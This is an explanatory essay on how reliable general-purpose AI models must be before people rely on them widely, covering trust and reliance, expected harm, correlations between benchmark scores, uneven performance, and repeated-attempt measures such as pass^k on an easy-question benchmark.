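# How Reliable General-Purpose AI Must Be Before It Is Trusted at Scale

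## What does it mean to trust an AI system, and what could justify it?

A general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is one that people can use for many tasks it wasn't separately built or tested for. It is usually built on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. These systems write, translate, program and explain, often very well, but they still occasionally make errors, some on questions a child could answer. How much people should trust them depends a good deal on what they are used for.

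The same AI model might do three different jobs. An office worker asks it to draft an email, reads the draft and sends it. A self-employed designer asks it whether she can deduct the rent on her studio, and fills in her tax return accordingly. An online shop connects it to the payment system and lets it read customers' complaints and issue refunds with nobody checking. In the shop the model works as an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody specifies each of those steps in advance. That is why agents save so much work, but it also means they can take steps that nobody wanted.

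### Reliance and trust

Reliance is acting on a system's output as if it were correct. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) adopts the definition that relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. A person can do that without believing it will, or without noticing. The shop relies on the model completely, while the office worker relies on it only a little because he reads every line.

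In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, Lee and See (2004) define trust as a person's attitude that another person or a machine acting for them will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trust tends to produce reliance, but an operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on advisers they say they trust less. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. Heavy use of a system is therefore poor evidence that its users trust it, and even weaker evidence that they should trust it.

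Many philosophers would say that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trusting people, which means depending on their good will, from merely relying on their habits, their fear or their wish for profit. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can have confidence in a competent AI system and be vulnerable to what it does, but cannot trust it, because it has no feelings towards them and cannot bear responsibility. Ryan also argues that talk of trustworthy AI draws responsibility away from those who build and use it. Manzini and colleagues answer that mere reliance, as philosophers describe it, suits things that behave with law-like regularity, which AI systems often do not.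 They add that people can trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting its developers, whose interests may or may not match the user's. This second point concedes much of what Ryan wants, since it returns attention to the developers. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary speakers found it natural to say that they trust an AI and odd to say that they trust the moon. This disagreement matters little to the question of how reliable a system must be, because someone deciding whether to act on an AI system's tax answer needs the same evidence whether her attitude is called trust or reliance.

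### When trust is warranted

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) treats trust as the expectation that a system will keep a stated contract. A contract is any behaviour the user counts on in particular circumstances, and a system is trustworthy for that contract if it can keep it. The office worker's contract might be that the email draft conveys what the worker meant, in a suitable tone. The designer's might be that the answer is correct under current law for someone in her position, and the shop's that the agent pays the refunds the shop's policy allows and no others. The same model may be trustworthy for the first contract but not the third.

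Spelling out the contract also shows why a single accuracy figure is less informative than it looks. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance. If an explanation of how the model works reveals that it does better on certain recognisable kinds of case, a user can reasonably trust it more on those cases, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

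Warranted trust is trust that rests on evidence that the system will do what people rely on it to do. Jacovi and colleagues give a stricter, causal version, in which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring a user's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If the designer believes the tax answer because the prose is assured and the app looks expensive, she would trust a worse model just as readily if it had the same prose and app. Her trust is therefore unwarranted even if the answer is right. This is a real risk with language models, because their errors are usually as fluent as their correct answers. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites earlier research in which people took fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility, whether or not the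 content was credible.

Trusting a system too little is also a problem. Lee and See compare two cases. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. Avoiding both means matching reliance to what the automation can do, function by function, since a machine may be excellent in one mode and poor in another. This is unusually hard with a general-purpose system. The office worker and the designer type into the same box and get back the same sort of paragraph, with nothing to mark where the system passes from tasks it does well to tasks it does badly.

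### Where the evidence could come from

One source of evidence is the system's reasoning. People trust a doctor more when she cites respectable studies, and they might trust a model more if they could see that it reached its answer in a sensible way. Jacovi and colleagues attach two conditions: the user must understand how the model reached its answer, and must already have some idea of what good reasoning on the subject looks like. The designer probably doesn't meet the second condition, since she needed to ask. The first is hard for anyone to meet because, as Vardi and Sedoc (2026) note in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, a model's account of its reasoning may not reflect what drove the answer.

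The remaining basis for trust is the system's record, just as people trust a doctor for her long history of correct diagnoses. The record may consist of expert opinion, results from real use, or scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Jacovi and colleagues describe this kind of trust as "trust in the evaluation scheme". It is warranted only if the test cases resemble the cases the user will bring and the scoring measures what the contract promises. A benchmark of standard tax questions with one right answer each may meet neither condition for a designer who also sleeps in her studio. Yet organisations rely heavily on benchmarks. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports their use in release criteria, marketing and procurement guidelines, and argues that benchmarks cannot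 give assurance about performance in different domains or for different groups of users.

Even a good track record describes many cases, and the designer has only one. For that reason, Karnatak and colleagues argue that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for warranted reliance. They say a system must also make its limits visible at the moment of use, let users inspect and contest its output, and take users' own knowledge seriously. This seems right for the tax question, where someone is present to use the warning. It is harder to apply to the refund agent, which has no reader to warn, so responsibility falls on whoever decided to let it run unattended. The framework also offers only principles, with no way to score a system.

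Vardi and Sedoc offer a way to measure the warrant for a single recommendation on a question with no answer key. Suppose a designer asks whether to form a company or stay self-employed. Their procedure puts the question to the model several times, then repeats it with the options reordered or the wording changed. If the recommendation changes, it has no warrant. The procedure next adds plausible details, such as a planned hire, and a recommendation that changes at this stage has only conditional warrant. Finally, it tests broader or neighbouring situations. A recommendation that changes only at this last stage has basic warrant, and one that never changes has strong warrant. Across 100 test questions, higher grades were associated with more agreement among people who judged the same questions independently. The association was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for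 six. However, agreement doesn't establish truth, and a model can be consistently wrong, so the test is better at identifying advice people shouldn't rely on than at confirming that advice is reliable.

### Expected harm

Whether to rely on a system depends partly on what happens when it fails, so evidence that it usually meets its contract is not enough to decide. Arguments about AI often confuse five quantities that matter to this decision. Two of them are capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time, and reliability, which is how consistently it does those things correctly. A model that works out the designer's deduction correctly on three attempts out of five is capable of the task but not reliable at it.

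The failure rate is the probability that one use of the system, drawn from a stated range of uses, goes wrong. The words about range are essential. Engineers build a similar condition into their own notion of reliability, which *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* gives as the probability that an item performs a required function under given conditions for a stated time. A failure rate for "tax questions" averages over easy and strange ones, and may be far too low for the strange ones. Severity is how much harm a failure does when it happens, and the last quantity is simply the number of uses. Expected harm is a product:

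expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average severity

The numbers in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the model makes a mistake once in every 100 uses in each of the three jobs, that the office workers who use it catch nine mistakes in ten before sending, and that nobody catches any other mistakes.

| Job | Uses per month | Failure rate | Average severity | Expected harm per month |
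|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $2 | $2,000 |
| Answering tax questions | 100,000 | 1% | $300 | $300,000 |
| Issuing refunds | 20,000 | 1% | $50 | $10,000 |

The model is equally accurate with emails and tax questions and fails 1,000 times a month at each, but the tax failures do 150 times the harm. Growth in use matters as much as accuracy. If engineers cut the refund agent's failure rate to a tenth while it handled a hundred times as many refunds, expected harm would rise tenfold.

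Expected harm doesn't show how losses are distributed. The refund agent's 200 failures might cost $50 each, or one might cost $10,000 and the rest nothing. Expected harm is the same in both cases, but a small shop could more easily absorb the first. Expected harm also leaves out the benefit of using the system, which depends on what the user would have done otherwise. On these figures, a tax question carries an expected harm of $3, which may be worth accepting if the designer would otherwise have guessed, but not if she would have asked a competent friend.

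### The argument from broad competence

People who favour wide reliance on general-purpose systems seldom have a separate failure rate for every use. They reason from breadth, roughly as follows.

1. The system does well at many varied tasks.
2. Doing well at many tasks predicts doing well at others.
3. So people may rely on the system generally.

This is a reasonable argument. Employers give a capable new employee work they have never seen her do, and they would get little done if they waited for proof on each task. Anyone who rejects the argument outright also has to accept that people will often not use AI for work it could do well.

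The first premise depends on what "does well" means. Testing that premise requires knowing how consistently leading models get easy questions right, and what makes an agent reliable besides its average success rate. The second premise is an empirical claim about whether success on one task carries over to the next.

Even if both are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that doing well is doing well enough for whatever people will use the system for. With the invented figures above, a system that is wrong once in 100 times does little damage in email and a great deal in tax advice. This assumption raises the questions of how accurate a system must be before relying on it makes sense, whether matching a person is enough, and why rare errors matter more as more people use the same system. A defender of the argument could conclude instead that general reliance is justified except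 where failure would do serious harm, but then someone has to say which uses are exceptions and show that serious errors are rare enough in the rest. How much of the argument anyone can act on depends on how much testing that would take and whether what regulators and developers now require comes close to it.

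## Does doing well at many tasks show that a model will do well at the next one?

The second premise of the argument from broad competence is that doing well at many tasks predicts doing well at others. Employers assume this when they hire, as do universities when they admit students on their exam results. The assumption is a good one for people but less clearly so for AI models, which have only some of the features that make it work for people.

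### Why exams work for people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. For example, people with better verbal skills tend to have better memories and do better at spatial puzzles. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between such tests as roughly 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Psychologists study these correlations with factor analysis, a statistical method that tries to explain many test scores with a few underlying variables, called factors. In people, the largest is a general factor, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in performance. A test of a few abilities therefore helps predict many others. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues,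 2023) notes that such tests also predict how well people do at school and at work.

Still, a correlation of 0.5 means that one score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. Examiners can be more confident than the correlation alone would justify because they also know roughly the order in which people learn things. Almost everyone who can do calculus can add, because they had to learn addition first, so an examiner who has watched a student solve an integral doesn't need to test her addition. For the same reason, a client who hears an accountant explain a difficult point of tax law can assume that the accountant knows the easy ones.

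### General factors in model performance

Models' abilities correlate too. Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public benchmark that includes summarising news, answering questions and solving mathematical problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), explained 82% of the variation between models. They suggested that estimates of these abilities could help predict performance on an untested task, provided someone knows which abilities it needs. Their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, as expected with only 29 language models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced much the same factors.

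Ilić and Gignac had a larger sample, 591 models with scores on 12 tests. Every test correlated positively with every other, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Both figures are higher than the human ones, partly because of the tests. Benchmarks often have hundreds of questions, so chance affects the scores less than in a short human test, and none of the 12 covered spatial ability, so the set was narrower than a full intelligence test. But even among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The general factor also isn't simply a measure of model size. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the curve that Ilić and Gignac fitted to model size explains only 25% of the variation in the general factor.

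Ilić and Gignac argue that a reliable general factor would justify giving each model a single overall score. Capability indices, which combine results from many benchmarks into one number, depend on the same reasoning. This is evidence for the second premise. A company that knows one model beats another on ten varied benchmarks can reasonably expect it to do better on an eleventh.

But the designer with the tax question wants to know whether the model she is using will answer it correctly, and she can't learn that from a correlation across models. Suppose three models answer 70%, 80% and 90% of standard tax questions correctly, and 20%, 30% and 40% of questions about homes that double as studios. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet the best model still gets most of the studio questions wrong. Similarly, the models that Ilić and Gignac studied averaged 72% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice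 test of how an everyday scene is likely to continue, and 18% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with no options to choose from. Scores on the two tests still correlated at 0.58.

The correlations may also be weaker among the models that people choose between. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* that the factors researchers extract depend heavily on which models and benchmarks they include. A sample that ranges from very small to very large models tends to produce high correlations, because the large ones are better at nearly everything. Among a few closely matched leading models, particular strengths and weaknesses matter more. Even in the wide sample, the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions that Ilić and Gignac took from the same elementary mathematics exam. Both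 sets were short, but the standard correction for length raises the correlation only to about 0.44.

### The jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), which describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and others worked without it. On 18 realistic consulting tasks, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. On a business problem that the researchers chose because it lay outside GPT-4's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

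GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the experiment doesn't show how often consultants run into problems like the last one, which the researchers picked because the model would fail at it. The experiment's more lasting lesson is that skilled professionals, working in their own field, often didn't notice when they had moved from a task the model did well to one it did badly.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks this unevenness persists. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) she writes that "today's AI systems perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't". She argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. In one study she cites, Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday,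 but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190 whatever the size of those five, yet all the models did substantially worse on such problems. The correlations above contradict any claim that success on one task carries no information about success on similar tasks. Mitchell's examples better support the narrower claim that models don't reliably have the easier skills that people would assume from the harder ones.

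Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested that narrower claim on 32 models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-science project BLOOM). They gave the models five kinds of problem: additions, anagrams, questions about the location of cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable. They rated each problem's difficulty by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it, and put each problem to the models in 15 wordings. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning that the model gave no real answer.

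Problems that people found harder were also harder for the models, so human intuitions about difficulty were somewhat useful. But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, however low. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on everything up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest problems right, after allowing for guesses.

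Newer models also avoided fewer questions. GPT-4 almost never avoided one, but wrong answers had replaced much of the avoidance. The drop was partly due to more intelligible responses, since many of the early models' "avoidant" responses were text that nobody could read as an answer. But a plausible wrong answer is harder for a user to notice than nonsense. When Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked people to check the models' responses, the only tasks on which people seldom accepted wrong answers were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify. The office worker can also check each draft email easily because he knows what he meant to write, but the designer doesn't have a comparable advantage.

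The study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same failures in newer systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). These examples show that the failures can still happen, but not how often. The 2026 paper by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues reports more systematic results, which are more encouraging. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored between 89% and 99% on five benchmarks whose questions were easy in nearly every respect. Reasoning models were also clearly better than others at picking out the relevant information in a question, the skill that the kiwi problem tests.

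Progress has therefore made easy tasks much safer, but models are still better at some abilities than others. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, reports that newer models generally beat older ones, but not consistently across all abilities. A high average can also hide an important weakness. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five models got nearly every multiple-choice question right, but their errors were concentrated on questions where scientific knowledge is still changing and on those that required Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability in light of new evidence. Genetic counsellors use this reasoning to estimate how likely a couple's child is to inherit a disease. Only a test made up of easy questions can show how close to perfect the leading models now are on them.

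### What people infer from one answer

Uneven performance would do less harm if people could anticipate it. An accountant who is excellent at income tax but bad at inheritance tax is still useful to a client who knows this. So it matters what people conclude about a model from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people draw these conclusions the human generalization function.

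They illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who tries the first will probably use it only for arithmetic, while a user who sees the second solve an advanced problem may use it for all her mathematics, including single-variable calculus. The better model then makes more mistakes in use, because its success on a hard problem led her to give it questions it can't answer.

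To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey. Each participant saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks and ranged from law to tracking the positions of players in a football match. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 examples.

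People's inferences were fairly predictable. On pairs it had not seen, BERT predicted which would change people's estimates much better than a method that used only whether the first answer was right. The probability it gave that people would change their estimates averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Reacting more to wrong answers is sensible, but it doesn't help a user who sees only right ones. For example, after Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players who swapped positions, people expected it to solve an almost identical problem, which it got wrong.

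Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations, as BERT estimated them, with the actual answers of eight models. They scored each expectation as follows:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the probability that the person assigned to a correct answer, and α sets how much it matters to doubt the model when it is wrong, compared with trusting it when it is right. Someone who thinks the model has probability b of being right expects to gain b by using it and α(1 − b) by not using it. She should therefore use it only if b is at least α/(1 + α). If α is 1, that threshold is 50%. If α is 99, because errors are very costly, it is 99%. These are the average scores for three of the eight models, at four thresholds:

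| Threshold | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the highest score at the 50% threshold and the lowest at 99%. Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, had the highest score at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models too widely where mistakes have serious consequences.

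The table suggests only that as models improved, their remaining errors didn't become any easier for people to foresee. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model gets wrong, so it mostly measures how much people doubted the model on those questions. People would have given GPT-4 and Alpaca almost the same chance of being right on the questions each got wrong, a little over 60%. The researchers also divide each model's score by the highest score that model could have achieved, so GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer errors. A hospital would therefore be wrong to replace GPT-4 with Alpaca because of this table.

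The results also warrant caution because the models date from 2023 or earlier, participants weren't told which model they were judging, and each participant saw only one answer before revising an estimate. Someone who uses the same model every day has far more evidence, though what she learns about it may not apply to its replacement.

### Whether a test measures what it claims

Organisations choosing a model look at benchmark scores, which summarise thousands of answers, but they still have to generalise from the benchmark to their own work. They can do that only if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test of "reasoning" that models can pass by remembering the answers has low construct validity, however many questions it contains.

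*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review counts every benchmark equally, so it may be unfair to the few that developers and buyers rely on most, and reviewers often disagreed on some of the categories, which required judgement. But the weaknesses are common enough that some benchmarks in use must have them.

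A small choice in a test's design can limit what its scores predict. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle more awkward numbers. Tests written for people also rest on assumptions that may not apply to models. Mitchell points out that a bar exam is designed for candidates who haven't memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests it had already seen the earlier problems or similar ones.

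Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues examined what the questions in 20 benchmarks required. They checked whether each benchmark covered a good range of difficulty in the abilities it claimed to test and made only low demands on other abilities. No benchmark did well on both counts. One test of medical calculation mainly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text. The researchers chose their own cut-offs, and a test of uniformly easy questions would fail the first check even if those were the questions a user cared about. But differences in what the questions require explain much of the apparent unevenness in a model's performance. A 14-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that all supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The lowest score came from a set of much harder problems, and one of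 the middle scores came from a test that also required a lot of scientific knowledge.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

This suggests a better way to generalize than counting a model's successes. Burnell and colleagues had already noted that predicting performance on a new task requires knowing which abilities the task needs. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed a way to identify those abilities for individual questions.

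They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters. The researchers ran 15 models on the same questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The DeepSeek model above had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. The demand level of a typical question was only 2 in its best benchmark and around 4 or 5 in its worst.

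For each model, the researchers trained a simple program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They judged the predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, as would using the model's average accuracy, which assigns the same chance of success to every question. Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the program scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen in training and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, the score on new tasks was 0.85. Microsoft's summary of the work reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but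 that figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks.

These results partly support the second premise. A model's past performance predicts its performance on new tasks well above chance, once someone has worked out what the old and new tasks require. The results also explain why success on many tasks is weak evidence by itself. Fifty correct answers to easy questions are only slightly more informative than ten, and they provide no evidence about a question that requires an ability they didn't test.

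The method is still some way from what the designer or the online shop would need. At 0.75, the program ranks one pair in four the wrong way round. In a 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, its accuracy on new benchmarks also fell most for reasoning models, which people increasingly use. The researchers think this is mainly because their questions missed many combinations of demands and too few were hard enough to challenge strong models, so better data could help. But they tested the method on questions with text answers, not on agents.

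The predicted probabilities were more accurate than the rankings might suggest. On new benchmarks, they differed from the actual success rates by about four percentage points on average. An error of that size hardly matters to someone choosing between two models or deciding which questions to pass to a person, but it matters a great deal to the shop in the invented example, whose refund agent fails once in 100 uses. If a forecast of 99% success is four points too high, the agent actually fails 5% of the time, and the shop can find this out only by checking the agent's work on a sample of its own customers' complaints.

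## How often do leading models get easy questions right every time?

A shop that tests its AI refund agent on a sample of complaints may get a different result if it repeats the test. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Most benchmarks either average over single attempts or give credit if any of several attempts succeeds. Neither score shows whether the agent will handle the same easy complaint correctly every time.

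### Right once or right every time

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, independent of its other attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, unless the model always succeeds or always fails.

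| Right on one attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96.1% | 85.1% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99.6% | 98.4% |

A model that solves a task 90% of the time therefore looks almost perfect on pass@4 and mediocre on pass^4. Pass@k makes sense when somebody can recognise a correct answer. A programmer who can test four versions of a program needs only one of them to work. Pass^k makes more sense for work that a system does repeatedly with nobody checking, such as processing refunds. The designer asks her tax question once and can't tell whether the answer is right, so she needs to know p for questions like hers, and p is the same whichever measure is reported.

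Over a whole benchmark, though, pass@4 and pass^4 together can distinguish an inconsistent model from one that consistently fails certain tasks, even if their averages are the same. For example, two models could both average 90% on ten tasks. One that solves each task 90% of the time has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of about 66%. One that always solves nine of the tasks and never solves the tenth scores 90% on both measures.

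### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied pass^k to questions that most people find easy. Google DeepMind released the exam in November 2026 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

The researchers began with popular social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 questions and found that many of the questions tested several skills at once, so they drew up a list of 23 narrower skills, including basic arithmetic, common-sense physics and following strict instructions about format. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. A seed had to meet three requirements:

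- It tested only one of the skills.
- At least one of five models on a "calibration panel" got it wrong at least once in four attempts.
- Reviewers agreed that the task was easy to explain, that people could do it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd.

This produced 321 seeds. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the skills. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family consists of a seed and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs "in the forefront" of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers published 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private,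 which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

The main measure is family pass^4. According to Faisal, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers every question correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The researchers asked each model each question six times, without letting it search the web or run code. Yao and colleagues' formula estimates pass^4 from more than four attempts by calculating the proportion of possible sets of four that contain no mistakes. Six attempts make 15 sets of four, and a single mistake appears in ten of them, so by this formula one wrong answer out of the 24 for a family reduces the model's credit for that family to a third.

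Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, and all scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, got 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest model got 18.6%. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

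The best available model was right every time on roughly 126 of 136 families of easy questions. With so few families, chance could shift a score like Astra's by four or five points up or down, so small differences between models mean little. The difference between 92.4% and 73.7% is much too large to be due to chance, even though both models are among the strongest available.

### Where the mistakes are

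Faisal gives Astra's accuracy on single attempts as 97.8%. If Astra had that same chance of getting every question right, it would get all 16 answers in a family right about 70% of the time (0.978^16). Its actual score of 92.4% is far higher, so most of its mistakes must come from a small number of families, and it must get nearly all the others right practically every time.

Clustered mistakes are better for users than scattered ones if users can recognise the clusters. For example, most users could remember that a model makes mistakes when counting things in pictures. Knowing that it fails on one wording of a question but not another would be much less useful.

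The clearest such boundary in the exam is between questions with images and text-only questions. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, these include the 31% of wrong answers that misjudged a position, direction or path in an image and the 23% that miscounted objects. The high share is partly due to the exam's makeup, since 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, include an image. But a model can only misread an image if there is one, so at least 73% of the wrong answers came from those 58% of the questions. The error rate on questions with images is therefore at least about twice the rate on text-only questions.

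Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer before they answered improved visual perception far less than it improved performance on text and symbolic tasks. This is probably because a model that has misread a picture then reasons carefully from the misreading. Most of these failures would never come up for the office worker, whose emails contain no pictures. They matter more for the online shop. If its refund agent has to work out from a customer's photo how many glasses in a box are broken, it is doing one of the things that models most often got wrong.

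Kelly and colleagues asked whether models fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. The perfect scores on family pass@4 point to inconsistency, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because many easy questions have only a few plausible answers. A model that can't do the task may still guess correctly in one of its four attempts. Choosing at random among three possible answers gives an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. Luck may therefore account for part of the pass@4 scores, particularly on counting tasks.

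### Is this an everyday error rate?

In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) concludes that roughly one in thirteen easy questions still trips up the best model on repeated tries. For an ordinary person checking a tax calculation, he calls the score reassuring but not a guarantee. The score doesn't support either the worry or the reassurance. One in thirteen is the proportion of families in which Astra got at least one of its 16 answers wrong. On single attempts, it was wrong about once in 45. Even that figure would be misleading as an error rate for everyday easy questions, because the researchers kept a seed only if a model had already failed it.

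An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose someone writes 1,000 easy questions. Every model fails once in 1,000 attempts on 900 of them and once in ten on the other 100, so the average failure rate is about 1.1%. Five models then attempt each question four times, and the writer keeps only the questions that produce at least one mistake in the 20 attempts. The writer keeps about 18 of the 900 questions and 88 of the 100. The average failure rate on the remaining questions is about 8.3%, nearly eight times as high, although the models are the same.

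The real effect is probably smaller for the newest models. The researchers screened the seeds in May and June 2026 using a panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A successor may correctly answer a question that one of those models got wrong. Still, the screening has clearly influenced what the exam covers. Only three of the 136 families test basic arithmetic, which people need constantly, most likely because the panel seldom got it wrong.

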